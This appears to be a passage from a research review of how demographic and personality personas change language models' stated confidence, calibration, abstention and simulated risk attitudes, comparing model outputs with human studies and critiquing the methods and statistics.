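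Of the 18 card-game scores for these personas, 17 are below the score without a persona, and the worst persona is different for each model. This looks more like an effect of having a persona than of any particular race. The prompts support this reading, because each persona came with a short opening exchange in which the user assigned the role and the assistant promised to help, and the baseline had no such exchange. Giving the model the role of "a person" in the same kind of exchange would show how much of the loss is related to race.

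Cao and colleagues also see a stereotype in GPT-4o mini's results on simulated household tasks, where it scored 88% of its baseline with a male persona and 108% with a female one. All the race and baseline scores they list for this benchmark are even numbers, which suggests that it had 50 tasks. If so, the model completed 26 tasks at its baseline of 52%, about 23 as a man and about 28 as a woman. A difference of five tasks out of 50 could easily be chance, and Cao and colleagues report no significance test.

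*Principled Personas* (2025) found that adding an irrelevant detail to a persona, such as a name or a color, significantly affected performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail. So a change in accuracy under a racial persona is not enough to show that the model associates that race with ability.

### When lower confidence helps

A persona that makes a model less confident can improve or worsen its calibration, depending on how confident the model was to begin with. Let g be the model's original confidence minus its accuracy, in percentage points. If the persona lowers confidence by d points without affecting accuracy, the new gap is g − d, which is smaller in size than the original only if g is greater than d/2. A ten-point drop therefore helps only if the model was overconfident by more than five points.

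The baseline for these calculations comes from a study by Michael and colleagues, who found the hard-easy effect in language models. They preregistered their analyses and used six sets of questions without any persona. The table applies a hypothetical ten-point drop in confidence to some of their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. The logic puzzles come from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test.

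| Model and test | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap after a ten-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logic puzzles | 86% | 36% | +50 | +40 |
| GPT-4o, reading | 79% | 93% | −14 | −24 |
| o3, logic puzzles | 82% | 97% | −15 | −25 |
| o3, reading | 76% | 98% | −22 | −32 |

The same persona would bring GPT-4o's confidence closer to its accuracy on the puzzles but further from it on the reading questions. It would worsen o3's calibration on both, because puzzles that are hard for GPT-4o are easy for o3. The puzzle figures come from only 86 questions, but these gaps are far too large for the small sample to matter. As models improve, more tests become easy, so a diffident persona that once improved calibration on a test could later worsen it.

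A persona can improve average calibration while making it worse on easy questions. Across all the question sets, the models were overconfident by nine points on average. A persona that lowered confidence by ten points everywhere would change that gap to −1, which looks almost perfect, but it would make the models even more underconfident on easy tests. Researchers who test personas should therefore report calibration separately for hard and easy questions.

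### Personality instructions and their cost

*Judging with Personality and Confidence* reports how personality instructions affect confidence in a task with known answers. Five models rated how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and then stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model did this without a persona and with each of ten personas, one high and one low for each of the Big Five personality traits. The researchers counted a rating as correct if it matched a human assessor's.

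They used three measures, with confidence expressed as a number between 0 and 1:

R_O = 1 − mean confidence in wrong answers

R_U = mean confidence in right answers

HMR = 2 × R_O × R_U / (R_O + R_U)

R_O is high when the model has low confidence in its wrong answers, and R_U is high when it has high confidence in its correct ones. HMR, their harmonic mean, is high only if both are. Low conscientiousness scored higher than the default on R_O and HMR in all 24 combinations of model, prompt format and document collection. High neuroticism also reduced overconfidence and raised HMR for every model except DeepSeek-V3. Both personas lowered confidence in correct answers. In several models, high conscientiousness raised confidence in correct answers but also left the models too sure of wrong ones.

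The result for low conscientiousness is more surprising than the one for neuroticism, because the low-conscientiousness prompt doesn't mention confidence. It describes someone casual, disorganized and inclined to procrastinate, whereas the neuroticism prompt includes an instruction to mention fears and doubts.

Low conscientiousness may not have improved calibration in the usual sense, because HMR can rise while calibration gets worse. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its R_O is 0.1, its R_U is 0.9 and its HMR is only 0.18. If a persona makes it state 50% for every answer, its HMR rises to 0.5 and its ECE to 40 points. When a model gives every answer the same confidence, HMR is highest at 50%, whatever the accuracy. So any persona that makes a very confident model less confident will tend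 to raise its HMR. Lower confidence may have been better in this experiment, since the models often disagreed with the human assessors, but showing that would require the ECE.

The personas changed the ratings as well as the confidence. Low agreeableness consistently brought the ratings closer to the human assessors' ratings. With step-by-step instructions, it raised GPT-4o mini's agreement with the assessors on one collection from 0.246 to 0.283, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model therefore makes different mistakes under different personas, which can account for part of a change in R_O. To isolate the change in confidence, the researchers could compare confidence only on passages the model rated the same under both personas.

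The confidence scores contained some information about the human ratings. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict those ratings from GPT-4o mini's answers under all eleven conditions. Its agreement with the human ratings was 0.371 when it was also given the confidence scores and 0.347 when it wasn't.

### Expert roles in open-ended tasks

Most requests people make of models have no single right answer. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and made a second version of each with the role removed. Eight models answered both versions and continued for three to five turns with a simulated user. A language model graded the responses against a checklist, and a program checked whether they met explicit constraints, such as a required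 number of sentences. The roles are mostly occupations, so the results don't show how a demographic label like "woman" would affect responses.

These are the changes when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale:

| Model | Depth of expert content | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following explicit constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | −2.5 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
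| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −17.0 |

A persona can change a model's performance without changing its knowledge. In one example, a user asked for a way to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model gave a generic outline for a prediction program. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the answer included methods suited to the problem and a warning that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. Those four words contain no medical information, so the model must already have had it and not used it until the prompt included a role.

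The evidence on unsupported specifics is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The score fell in six of the eight models, but never by more than 2.5 points, and the decline disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for response length. Personas led to longer, more detailed answers, which gave the models more chances to include an unsupported statistic or citation. These details may still be a problem for users, whatever their cause, and they can make an answer sound certain even when the model has stated no confidence. The graders checked only whether the prompt or the conversation supported the details, not whether they were false.

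### Token probabilities and repeated answers

A persona can change how a model writes. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), models explained their judgments of possibly hateful posts in much simpler language when prompted as a person with no formal education than as a person with higher education. A confidence rating is also something the model writes, so a lower rating may just reflect how the character talks. To tell whether anything else has changed, researchers need a measure of confidence that doesn't rely on the model's self-reports.

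One such measure is the probability the model assigns to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the model computes a probability for each of the letters A to D before it writes one. Suppose it chooses C with a probability of 0.85 both as a man and as a woman, but states 80% confidence as a man and 65% as a woman. Then the persona has changed the model's stated confidence but not its choice of answer. If the probability of C is also lower as a woman, for instance 0.70, the persona has affected how the model answers the question.

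The comparison should be between changes, because the two measures often disagree even with no persona. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), six summaries of the token probabilities in the answers of Google's Gemma 3 together explained only 10% of the variation in its stated confidence. The useful quantity is

[stated(woman) − stated(man)] − [token(woman) − token(man)]

where each term is an average over the same questions. A value near zero means that the two measures moved together.

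Zhang and colleagues removed the request for a confidence rating from their prompts and found that accuracy stayed the same and the token probabilities hardly changed, so asking for a rating doesn't seem to distort the token probabilities. But in chat models these probabilities are often close to 1 for nearly every question, which leaves little room for a persona to have a visible effect. They are also misleading when the model writes out its reasoning first. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. Some companies also don't release the probabilities.

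Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave three small models about 14,000 multiple-choice questions under 16 identities, such as "Asian student", "white student" and "good student", and recorded the probability the models assigned to the correct answer. It was only 0.27 percentage points lower for negative descriptions such as "bad student" than for positive ones. With so many questions, even a difference this small is statistically significant. The racial identities showed no consistent pattern.

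This is some evidence that a racial label hardly affects a model's knowledge. However, the models had only one to three billion parameters. The researchers also didn't ask them to state their confidence, so the results can't show whether a label changes stated confidence without changing knowledge. The probability of the correct answer also mixes accuracy with confidence, because it falls when the model becomes less confident in a right answer or more confident in a wrong one.

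Poonia and Jain then copied internal activity from a run with one identity into a run with another, to find which parts of the model produce the effect. Replacing activity in the "Asian" or "white" runs with activity from a neutral run made the correct answer more likely, and they conclude that the replaced parts introduce bias. But they used only questions that the model had answered correctly in the run they copied from and wrongly in the run they copied into. On those questions, copying should make the correct answer more likely even if the original difference was due to chance.

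*Persona Switch* (2026) generates a plain answer and a role-play answer, then keeps the one with the larger average gap in probability between the most likely token and the second most likely. This raised average scores over the best alternative by 3.1 points for one model and 4.4 for another. The role-play prompt wasn't demographic, but the result suggests that token probabilities remain informative when a model is role-playing.

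Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. If it picks C in 18 of 20 runs as a man and 18 of 20 as a woman, a difference in stated confidence is probably only a difference in wording. The researcher has to let the output vary at random, or the runs will be nearly identical. For open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues took five responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured uncertainty by the spread across groups. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

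*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both token probabilities and repeated sampling with persona prompts, collecting 50 answers for each persona and question. The questions ask for moral ratings from 0 to 5, which have no correct answer, so the study can't measure calibration. A study of calibration would need to apply both techniques to demographic personas answering factual questions, and there seems to be little or no published work of this kind.

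### Abstaining and betting

A model's behavior might also show how sure it is. If a female persona really makes a model less confident in its answers, the model should withhold them more often or be less willing to bet on them.

Abstaining may not be independent of stated confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence without telling them what would come next. Kumaran then showed each model its answer again and had it either give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The study measured how well the ratings predicted this choice and how well they predicted correctness, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

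In four models without a reasoning mode, confidence ratings in words scored between 0.53 and 0.65 for predicting whether an answer was correct, not much better than chance. They scored 0.05 to 0.26 higher for predicting whether the model decided to give the answer. Token probabilities predicted correctness better, at 0.62 to 0.80, and in most cases did not predict the decision better than they predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. If so, when a persona lowers stated confidence and increases abstention, the two changes count as one piece of evidence, and token probabilities are needed to show whether the model has become less certain of the facts.

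Models also abstain badly when mistakes are costly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost k points, and abstaining scored zero. A model that believes it is right with probability c should answer if

c − k(1 − c) ≥ 0, or c ≥ k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 51% when penalties were 10 or more. Its decisions agreed with the rule only 19% of the time, because it kept answering. The other models also rarely abstained, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. So if a model abstains as rarely with a male persona as with a female one, it may just be insensitive to the penalty.

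Researchers have studied refusals under demographic personas more than deliberate abstention. Gupta and colleagues counted refusals, and *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examines unwarranted refusals under 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. But a refusal can come from safety training or from a stereotype about what the person can do, so it doesn't reliably measure doubt about a particular answer.

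Bets have a different problem: a persona may change a model's attitude to risk. If a model stakes less on its answers when given a female persona, it may be less sure of them or just more cautious with money. Researchers can avoid this problem by offering the model a choice between $10 if its answer is right and a 70% chance of $10 whether or not it is right. Both options are risky and offer the same prize, so caution gives the model no reason to prefer either. The choice depends only on whether the model puts its chance of being right above 70%, and varying that percentage shows where it switches.

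Researchers don't appear to have tried this kind of bet with demographic personas. Wang and colleagues' results suggest testing it first without a persona, on questions that are easy for the model and questions that are hard for it. If the model switched at the same percentage for both, its bets wouldn't depend on its chances of being right, so they couldn't show the effect of a persona.

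## Whether simulated groups differ as human groups do

A persona can change a model's gambles or stated confidence without making its answers more like real people's. To judge whether simulated groups differ as human groups do, a researcher needs to know how real groups differ on the same task. The researcher can then compare the direction of the difference (which group is more cautious), its size (how far apart the group averages are) and the spread within each group (how much its members differ among themselves).

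### Women and men on risk tasks

Many economists treat it as a fact that women are more risk-averse than men. Croson and Gneezy's 2009 review mostly supported that view, but it covered only ten studies. For *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, Filippin and Crosetto (2016) requested the data from 94 published replications of the Holt–Laury task and obtained them for 54, with about 7,000 participants in all. Women and men differed significantly in fewer than 10% of the studies, but in the pooled data women were more cautious by about one sixth of a standard deviation.

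A single study can easily miss a gap that small. The average replication had about 130 participants, but detecting such a gap 80% of the time takes more than 1,100. So the null results in individual studies are consistent with the small gap that the pooled result shows.

Other tasks produce larger gaps. Filippin (2022), in *Gender differences in risk attitudes*, compares four of them. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread:

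| Task | Gap between women and men, in SDs | Overlap of the two groups | Chance that a random woman is more cautious than a random man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb task | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Holt–Laury | 0.17 | 93% | 55% |
| Eckel–Grossman | 0.55 | 78% | 65% |
| Investment game | 0.55 | 78% | 65% |

In the bomb task, participants decide how many of 100 boxes to collect, one of which hides a bomb that destroys their earnings if they collect it. In the Eckel–Grossman task, they pick one of five lotteries, ranging from a guaranteed $16 to an even chance of $48 or nothing. In the investment game, they divide a sum between a safe account and a lottery with a 50% chance of paying 2.5 times the stake.

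Filippin and Crosetto associate two features with a larger gap: a completely safe option and fixed 50–50 odds. The Eckel–Grossman task and the investment game have both, so it is unclear from the data which one matters. *Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2025) gives another reason not to generalize from one task. In it, 88 students made choices with uncertain payoffs, then equivalent choices in which the price of a good was uncertain. With uncertain payoffs, the estimated r was 0.694 for women and 0.523 for men. With uncertain prices, it was 0.646 for women and 0.755 for men, though this reversed difference was not significant in most tests.

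The updated edition of Filippin's *Gender differences in risk attitudes* (IZA World of Labor) opens by stating that belief in a gender difference is stronger than the evidence for it. It also notes that gender explains only a small fraction of the variation in risk attitudes. The table implies that this fraction is less than 1% for Holt–Laury and about 7% for the two tasks with the largest gaps.

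The right benchmark for a model therefore depends on the task. GPT-5 barely reacted to gender in the Holt–Laury task, which is close to human behavior, because men and women barely differ there either. Filippin and Crosetto report that men usually invest 10% to 15% more of their endowment than women in the investment game. The 12-point gap in Llama's stock investments, in the test by Liu and colleagues, is about the same, if the two tasks are similar enough to compare. But when Llama classified the same personas, it called 94.5% of women and 24.5% of men risk-averse. If its labels divide a bell-shaped scale at a single point, those shares imply a gap of 2.3 SDs, more than four times the largest in the table.

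### Age

The evidence on age is less consistent. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) summarizes eight human studies. In Germany, Dohmen and colleagues found that age, gender, height and parental background substantially affected people's willingness to take risks. A Dutch study found that risk aversion, loss aversion and probability weighting varied with age and education. But in India, Binswanger found no significant differences by age, gender, education or wealth.

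In *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk-Averse?*, Lim uses survey answers from 15,000 people in the United States, Australia and Germany. The correlation between age and risk aversion is 0.10, so age accounts for about 1% of the variation. Lim also cites older research in which caution rose with age in households with little wealth and fell with age in wealthy ones. A model that makes every older persona more cautious would be wrong about wealthy households.

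### Women's and men's confidence

The human sample in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* provides a benchmark for confidence. About 1,160 people each answered ten yes-or-no questions that the researchers had built from facts in Wikipedia, and rated the chance that each answer was right. The payment rule made an honest rating the most profitable one. The researchers assigned the participants at random to three groups for a later test of AI advice, and these figures come from before anyone saw any advice:

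| Group | Women's confidence | Men's confidence | Women's accuracy | Men's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 64.2% | 68.8% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Advice with confidence | 66.9% | 70.0% | 60.6% | 64.1% |
| No advice | 67.0% | 68.9% | 65.4% | 64.4% |

Men were more confident than women in all three groups, by 3.2 points on average. Accuracy differed significantly only in the second group, where men did better. In that group women were slightly more overconfident than men (6.3 points against 5.9), because the gap in accuracy was larger than the gap in confidence. Across the three groups, women overestimated their accuracy by an average of 2.9 points and men by 5.6.

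The measured difference is real but small, about 0.16 standard deviations of individual ratings. It comes from one online sample and concerns overestimation, not overplacement.

Xu and colleagues found lower confidence under female personas in two models, which matches the direction of the human gap, but they give no numbers to compare with its size. When a model predicts its score out of ten, it would match a human gap of three percentage points by predicting one fewer correct answer as a woman than as a man on about one prompt in three. If it predicts two or three fewer every time, the simulated gap is much larger than the human one.

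A larger problem is that models' confidence ratings vary much less than people's, even without personas. When people and models answered the same 2,000 questions, the standard deviation of their confidence ratings was 20 points for people, 11 for Llama 3.1 8B, 6 for GPT-4o and 5 for o1. About 35% of the human ratings were exactly 50%, whereas GPT-4o's ratings averaged 94%. The models and the people were also unsure about different questions, and the correlation between their average ratings was only 0.08. A persona that lowered each of GPT-4o's ratings by three points would reproduce the gender gap but very little else about how people judge their own answers.

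### How a model can exaggerate a group and flatten it

These invented results from the Holt–Laury task show why the averages aren't enough:

| | Women's safe choices | Men's safe choices | SD within each group | Gap in SDs | Chance that a random woman is more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 0.17 | 55% |
| Model A | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.67 | 88% |
| Model B | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 76% |
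| Model C | 5.35 | 5.35 | 1.8 | 0 | 50% |

Model A gets the direction of the gender gap right but makes the gap ten times too large. Model B gets both averages exactly right, but its simulated women are nearly identical to one another, as are its men. Gender therefore predicts a simulated person's choices far better than it predicts a real person's. Model C ignores gender and is still closer to real people than A or B. When the human gap is small, a model that ignores a label can match people better than one that responds to it in the right direction.

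A model that always gives the most likely answer for a persona can exaggerate some group differences and erase others, even if its estimates for each group are accurate. Suppose 60% of women and 45% of men would refuse a certain gamble. The model would refuse every time it was given a female persona and accept every time it was given a male one. This would turn a gap of 15 percentage points into one of 100 and remove all variation within each group. If the figures were 60% and 55%, the model would refuse under both personas and the gap would disappear.

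Sampling a model's answers at random gives a realistic spread only if the model's probabilities are right. If the model gives a 95% probability that a woman will refuse a risk, about 95% of the simulated women will refuse it, even if far fewer real women would. Training text may well push the probabilities for men and women too far apart, since people write "women are more cautious" far more often than they write that two distributions overlap by 93%. This explanation is plausible, but the studies below measure only the models' answers and don't trace them back to the training text.

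### Fifteen thousand survey respondents

Lim's study is the largest direct comparison. It gave GPT-4o mini the profiles of the 15,000 survey respondents, including gender, age, income, education and work, and collected ten answers for each. The American and Australian surveys ask people to pick one of four statements about investing, from taking substantial risks (1) to taking none (4). The model's answers were riskier than people's on average, at 2.98 against 3.33. People's most common answer was 4, and the model's was 3.

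Lim then estimated how much each characteristic changes the answer when the others stay the same. The age figures here are the yearly estimates multiplied by 40:

| Characteristic | Change in people's risk aversion | Change in the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.215 | +0.126 |
| 40 years older | +0.08 | +0.20 |
| Employed | −0.106 | −0.374 |
| Married | −0.115 | −0.277 |
| One more year of education | −0.059 | −0.071 |

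In every row, the simulated effect has the same direction as the effect among the real respondents. But the model exaggerated the effects of age and marriage by a factor of about two and a half, and that of employment by three and a half. It also made people with higher incomes less risk-averse, although income had no significant effect among the real respondents once the other characteristics were held constant.

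Gender is the exception, because the model's gap is smaller than the human one after accounting for other characteristics. Yet the paper states that ChatGPT exaggerates women's risk aversion. These findings can both be true, because the reported correlations imply that the raw gap between women and men is about 0.37 points for people and 0.41 for the model. Women in the sample were less likely to have a job and less likely to come from the American survey, where both people and the model gave bolder answers. The model exaggerates the effect of employment, which accounts for much of its raw gender gap. Comparing only the raw averages would therefore suggest that GPT-4o mini reproduces the human gender gap almost perfectly.

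The spread looks right at first. The SD of all answers is 0.77 for people and 0.72 for the model, and Lim calls the similarity notable. But the variation comes from different places:

| | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| SD of all answers | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Share of variation that the profile, survey and year predict | 23% | 63% |
| SD of what remains | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The last row follows from the first two. Real people with the same profile differ from one another 1.5 times as much as the simulated ones do, but the model also exaggerates the differences between profiles. These two errors roughly cancel, so the overall SD is close to the human value and doesn't reveal either of them.

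A model that matches a group's answers may still not match those of the individuals in it. In a sample of 1,988 simulated American answers, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer as the real respondent 690 times, or 35%. Answering 3 every time would have matched 39%. Although the model was given detailed descriptions of the respondents, none of its 120 answers for those who said they take substantial risks was "substantial risks".

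The German results need some caution. That survey uses a scale from 0 to 10, which Lim converts to four levels, but the paper's rule assigns no level to 0. At least a quarter of the people who answered on this scale chose 0.

### Lottery players with random profiles

Jia and colleagues used lotteries instead of a survey question. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro with three lists totalling 35 choices. For each list, the model gave the last row at which it would take the first option. The researchers then estimated risk aversion (σ, which plays the same role as r in the Holt–Laury task), loss aversion (λ) and probability weighting.

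They ran the lists 300 times without a persona. In further runs they put a description before each list, such as the age, gender, education, marital status and home area of an imagined person, and told the model to consider how someone like that makes decisions. These are the results when the mix of descriptions followed real population figures:

| | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
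|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk aversion (σ) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| SD | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Average loss aversion (λ) | 3.47 | 1.52 | 2.17 | 2.94 |
| SD | 3.92 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 1.32 |

Personas didn't reliably make the models behave more like people. Gemini's average σ was 0.50 without a persona, almost the same as the human figure, and 0.76 with personas. Personas lowered GPT-4 Turbo's average from 0.60 to 0.24, which took it from more cautious than people to less cautious.

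All three simulated populations are also much more uniform than the real one. Their spread in risk aversion is about a third of the human spread, and their spread in loss aversion is between a ninth and a third. Part of this difference may come from the answer format, which required each simulated person to switch between the safer and riskier options somewhere in the list. If the human participants could choose the same option throughout, their results would include more extreme values. The tables don't identify the human sample, so the real people may have had quite different characteristics from the simulated ones.

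GPT-4 Turbo's female personas were slightly less risk-averse than its male ones, with a σ about 0.037 lower, which is the opposite of the human pattern. Claude's and Gemini's gender differences were even smaller and not significant. GPT-4 Turbo's gender difference is the only significant result in a table of 27 estimated effects for that model, and chance alone would produce one or two. The result is therefore better read as no clear gender difference than as a reversed stereotype.

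No model's risk aversion changed significantly when its persona was under 25 or over 55 rather than in between. However, Claude treated small probabilities differently with both the younger and older personas, and Gemini was more loss-averse with the younger ones.

Claude also produced a difference without a clear human counterpart. It was more risk-averse, by 0.04 to 0.06, with a gay, bisexual or asexual persona than with a heterosexual one. Jia and colleagues note that human studies may find no such difference, and say the mismatch could arise because the human samples are poor or because the model misrepresents these groups. The effect is only about 0.15 of the human SD, but it should count against the model until a study finds it in people, because a model's answers cannot be evidence about a group while their accuracy is in doubt.

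### Four cities and two languages

The studies by Lim and by Jia and colleagues leave open whether a model can represent people outside the countries that dominate its training text. The four-city study by Song and colleagues, with 1,307 real respondents, tests this. These are the estimates of r, with prompts in English:

| City | Respondents | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
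| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

GPT-4o ranks the four cities by caution in the same order as the human data, but it makes everyone too cautious and roughly doubles the gap between the most and least cautious cities, from 0.64 to 1.26. o1-mini is much closer to the human figures, with an average error of 0.27 compared with GPT-4o's 0.64, but it gets the order wrong, placing Dhaka first and Hong Kong third. GPT-4o is therefore better for identifying the most cautious city, and o1-mini for estimating how cautious a city is.

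According to the abstract, both models are more risk-averse than people, but this isn't true of o1-mini in Hong Kong. Lim found GPT-4o mini bolder than the survey respondents, so simulated people aren't always more cautious than real ones. The two studies used different models from the same company and measured risk differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

GPT-4o's correct order is limited evidence about culture, because the lotteries differed between cities and might explain the order. Only Sydney and Hong Kong used the same lotteries, except that the payoff numbers were 100 times larger in Hong Kong. Between these two cities, GPT-4o correctly makes Hong Kong more cautious, by 0.23 compared with 0.35 for people, while o1-mini makes Sydney more cautious. The two samples also differed in more than culture, since Sydney's was 80% male and on average twelve years younger.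 Giving the same lotteries to personas that differ only in their city would isolate what the models associate with the place.

The Dhaka sample is even more unusual, with 101 male taxi drivers, none of whom had a degree. Song and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety made the drivers hard to predict. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt never mentioned their occupation. The models were simulating men from Dhaka with a certain income and education, and taxi drivers may take more risks than other men with that background.

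The prompt also told the models to focus on comparing expected values. A model that did only this would be risk-neutral. This may help explain why o1-mini, a reasoning model, came so close to the people in Nanjing, who were nearly risk-neutral. It could have reached a similar result just by calculating expected values, without simulating how people in Nanjing treat risk.

Song and colleagues repeated the Hong Kong and Nanjing simulations in Chinese, expecting that the respondents' own language might improve the match. In all four cases it made the match worse:

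| | People | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o, Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.59 |
| o1-mini, Hong Kong | 0.765 | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.12 |
| o1-mini, Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.229 | 0.250 | 0.02 |

The only large change is GPT-4o's in the Nanjing survey, which uses Holt and Laury's payoffs. Switching to Chinese raised its simulated respondents' r from 0.357, which corresponds to five safe choices, to 0.951, which corresponds to seven. The human respondents' r of 0.130 corresponds to four. Chinese did not make every model more cautious, since o1-mini became less cautious in Hong Kong.

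The researchers' explanation is that models trained mostly on English don't fully capture Chinese cultural cues. That may be right, but they used only one translation of one prompt, and a different Chinese wording might have given a different result. Testing several translations, and several English rewordings for comparison, would show whether the language itself is responsible.

The study can say less about spread than its charts suggest. Song and colleagues find that the simulated distributions have much the same shape in every city, while the human ones vary and sometimes have two peaks. They conclude that the models apply a "one-size-fits-all" attitude to risk. However, they calculate each person's r from a formula,

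r = r₀ + α₁X₁

where X₁ stands for the person's age, gender, education and income, and r₀ and α₁ are the same for everyone in the sample. As printed, the formula has no term for the individual, so two men of the same age, education and income get the same r however differently they gambled. The charts therefore show differences between demographic profiles and leave out the variety within them.

The simulation method also removes some variety. Song and colleagues ran every choice three times and kept the majority answer, while real respondents chose only once. If a model picks the safer lottery 70% of the time, the majority answer from three runs is the safer lottery 78% of the time.

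### Measured traits in place of labels

If demographic profiles alone make simulated people too alike, adding more about each person might help. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, tried this with the ultimatum game. They built 1,000 agents from a survey of 1,000 Americans that measured 21 traits, including altruism, several kinds of risk aversion, overestimation, overplacement and dislike of having less than others. One version of each agent had all 21 traits, plus age, gender, country and a score on a reasoning test. Another had the six traits that best summarize the 21.

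In a game where two players divide 100 coins, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted almost any offer above 20 coins when they played the responder without a persona. People become gradually more willing to accept as the offer rises toward an even split. When the models were given traits, they rejected more of the unfair offers, and their acceptance rates rose with the offer more like people's do.

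To measure the match, Kitadai and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the results in one distribution to turn it into the other. If half of people offer 40 coins and half offer 50, while every simulated proposer offers 45, the averages are identical but the distance is five coins. It can therefore detect a missing spread that a comparison of averages would overlook. Lower is better:

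| Model | Role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

Traits reduced the distance in every case, by 13% to 33% for proposers and 24% to 69% for responders, but Gemini did better with six traits than with 21 in both roles. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that the model may follow a long list of traits too literally.

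The proposer distances are hard to reconcile with the offers, though. Without a persona, Gemini offered almost exactly 40 coins nearly every time, while people tend to offer close to 50. The distance between the two distributions should therefore be several coins, or several hundredths of the total, but the reported distance is 1.49 hundredths. The program may have compared something other than the offers themselves, such as how often each offer occurred. If so, a lower distance doesn't necessarily mean that the offers are closer in coins. The charts are safer evidence, and they show a mixed result for spread. Claude's offers became more varied with traits, while Gemini's moved from a cluster at 40 to a sharp peak at 50.

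Some of the improvement was also bound to happen, because giving the agents different descriptions introduces variety whether or not the descriptions are accurate. The researchers set the randomness of the output to zero, so without personas, 1,000 agents with the same prompt will give practically the same answer. If they all accept an offer of 30 or all reject it, they cannot reproduce people who accept it half the time. Shuffling the traits, so that each agent gets one person's altruism and another person's patience, would help to show how much of the gain depends on realistic combinations. Testing personas with only age, gender and country would show how much the traits add.

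Kitadai and colleagues acknowledge that the traits and the human game results came from different people. Their test can show that 1,000 agents together resemble a human population, but not that any agent plays like the person whose traits it has. They also don't report results by gender or age, so simulated women and men could still differ more or less than real ones do. Testing individual agents and group differences would require the same people to complete the trait survey and play the game.

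## Whether an effect holds across models, wordings and tasks

The claim that language models are less confident when prompted to answer as women covers many models and many ways of asking, but the evidence for it comes from a few models, one wording and one kind of test. If the effect disappears when a company releases a new model, or when a prompt describes "a female respondent" instead of telling the model "you are a woman", the result may still matter to people who use the original model and prompt. But it doesn't support a general claim about how language models respond to personas of women or older people.

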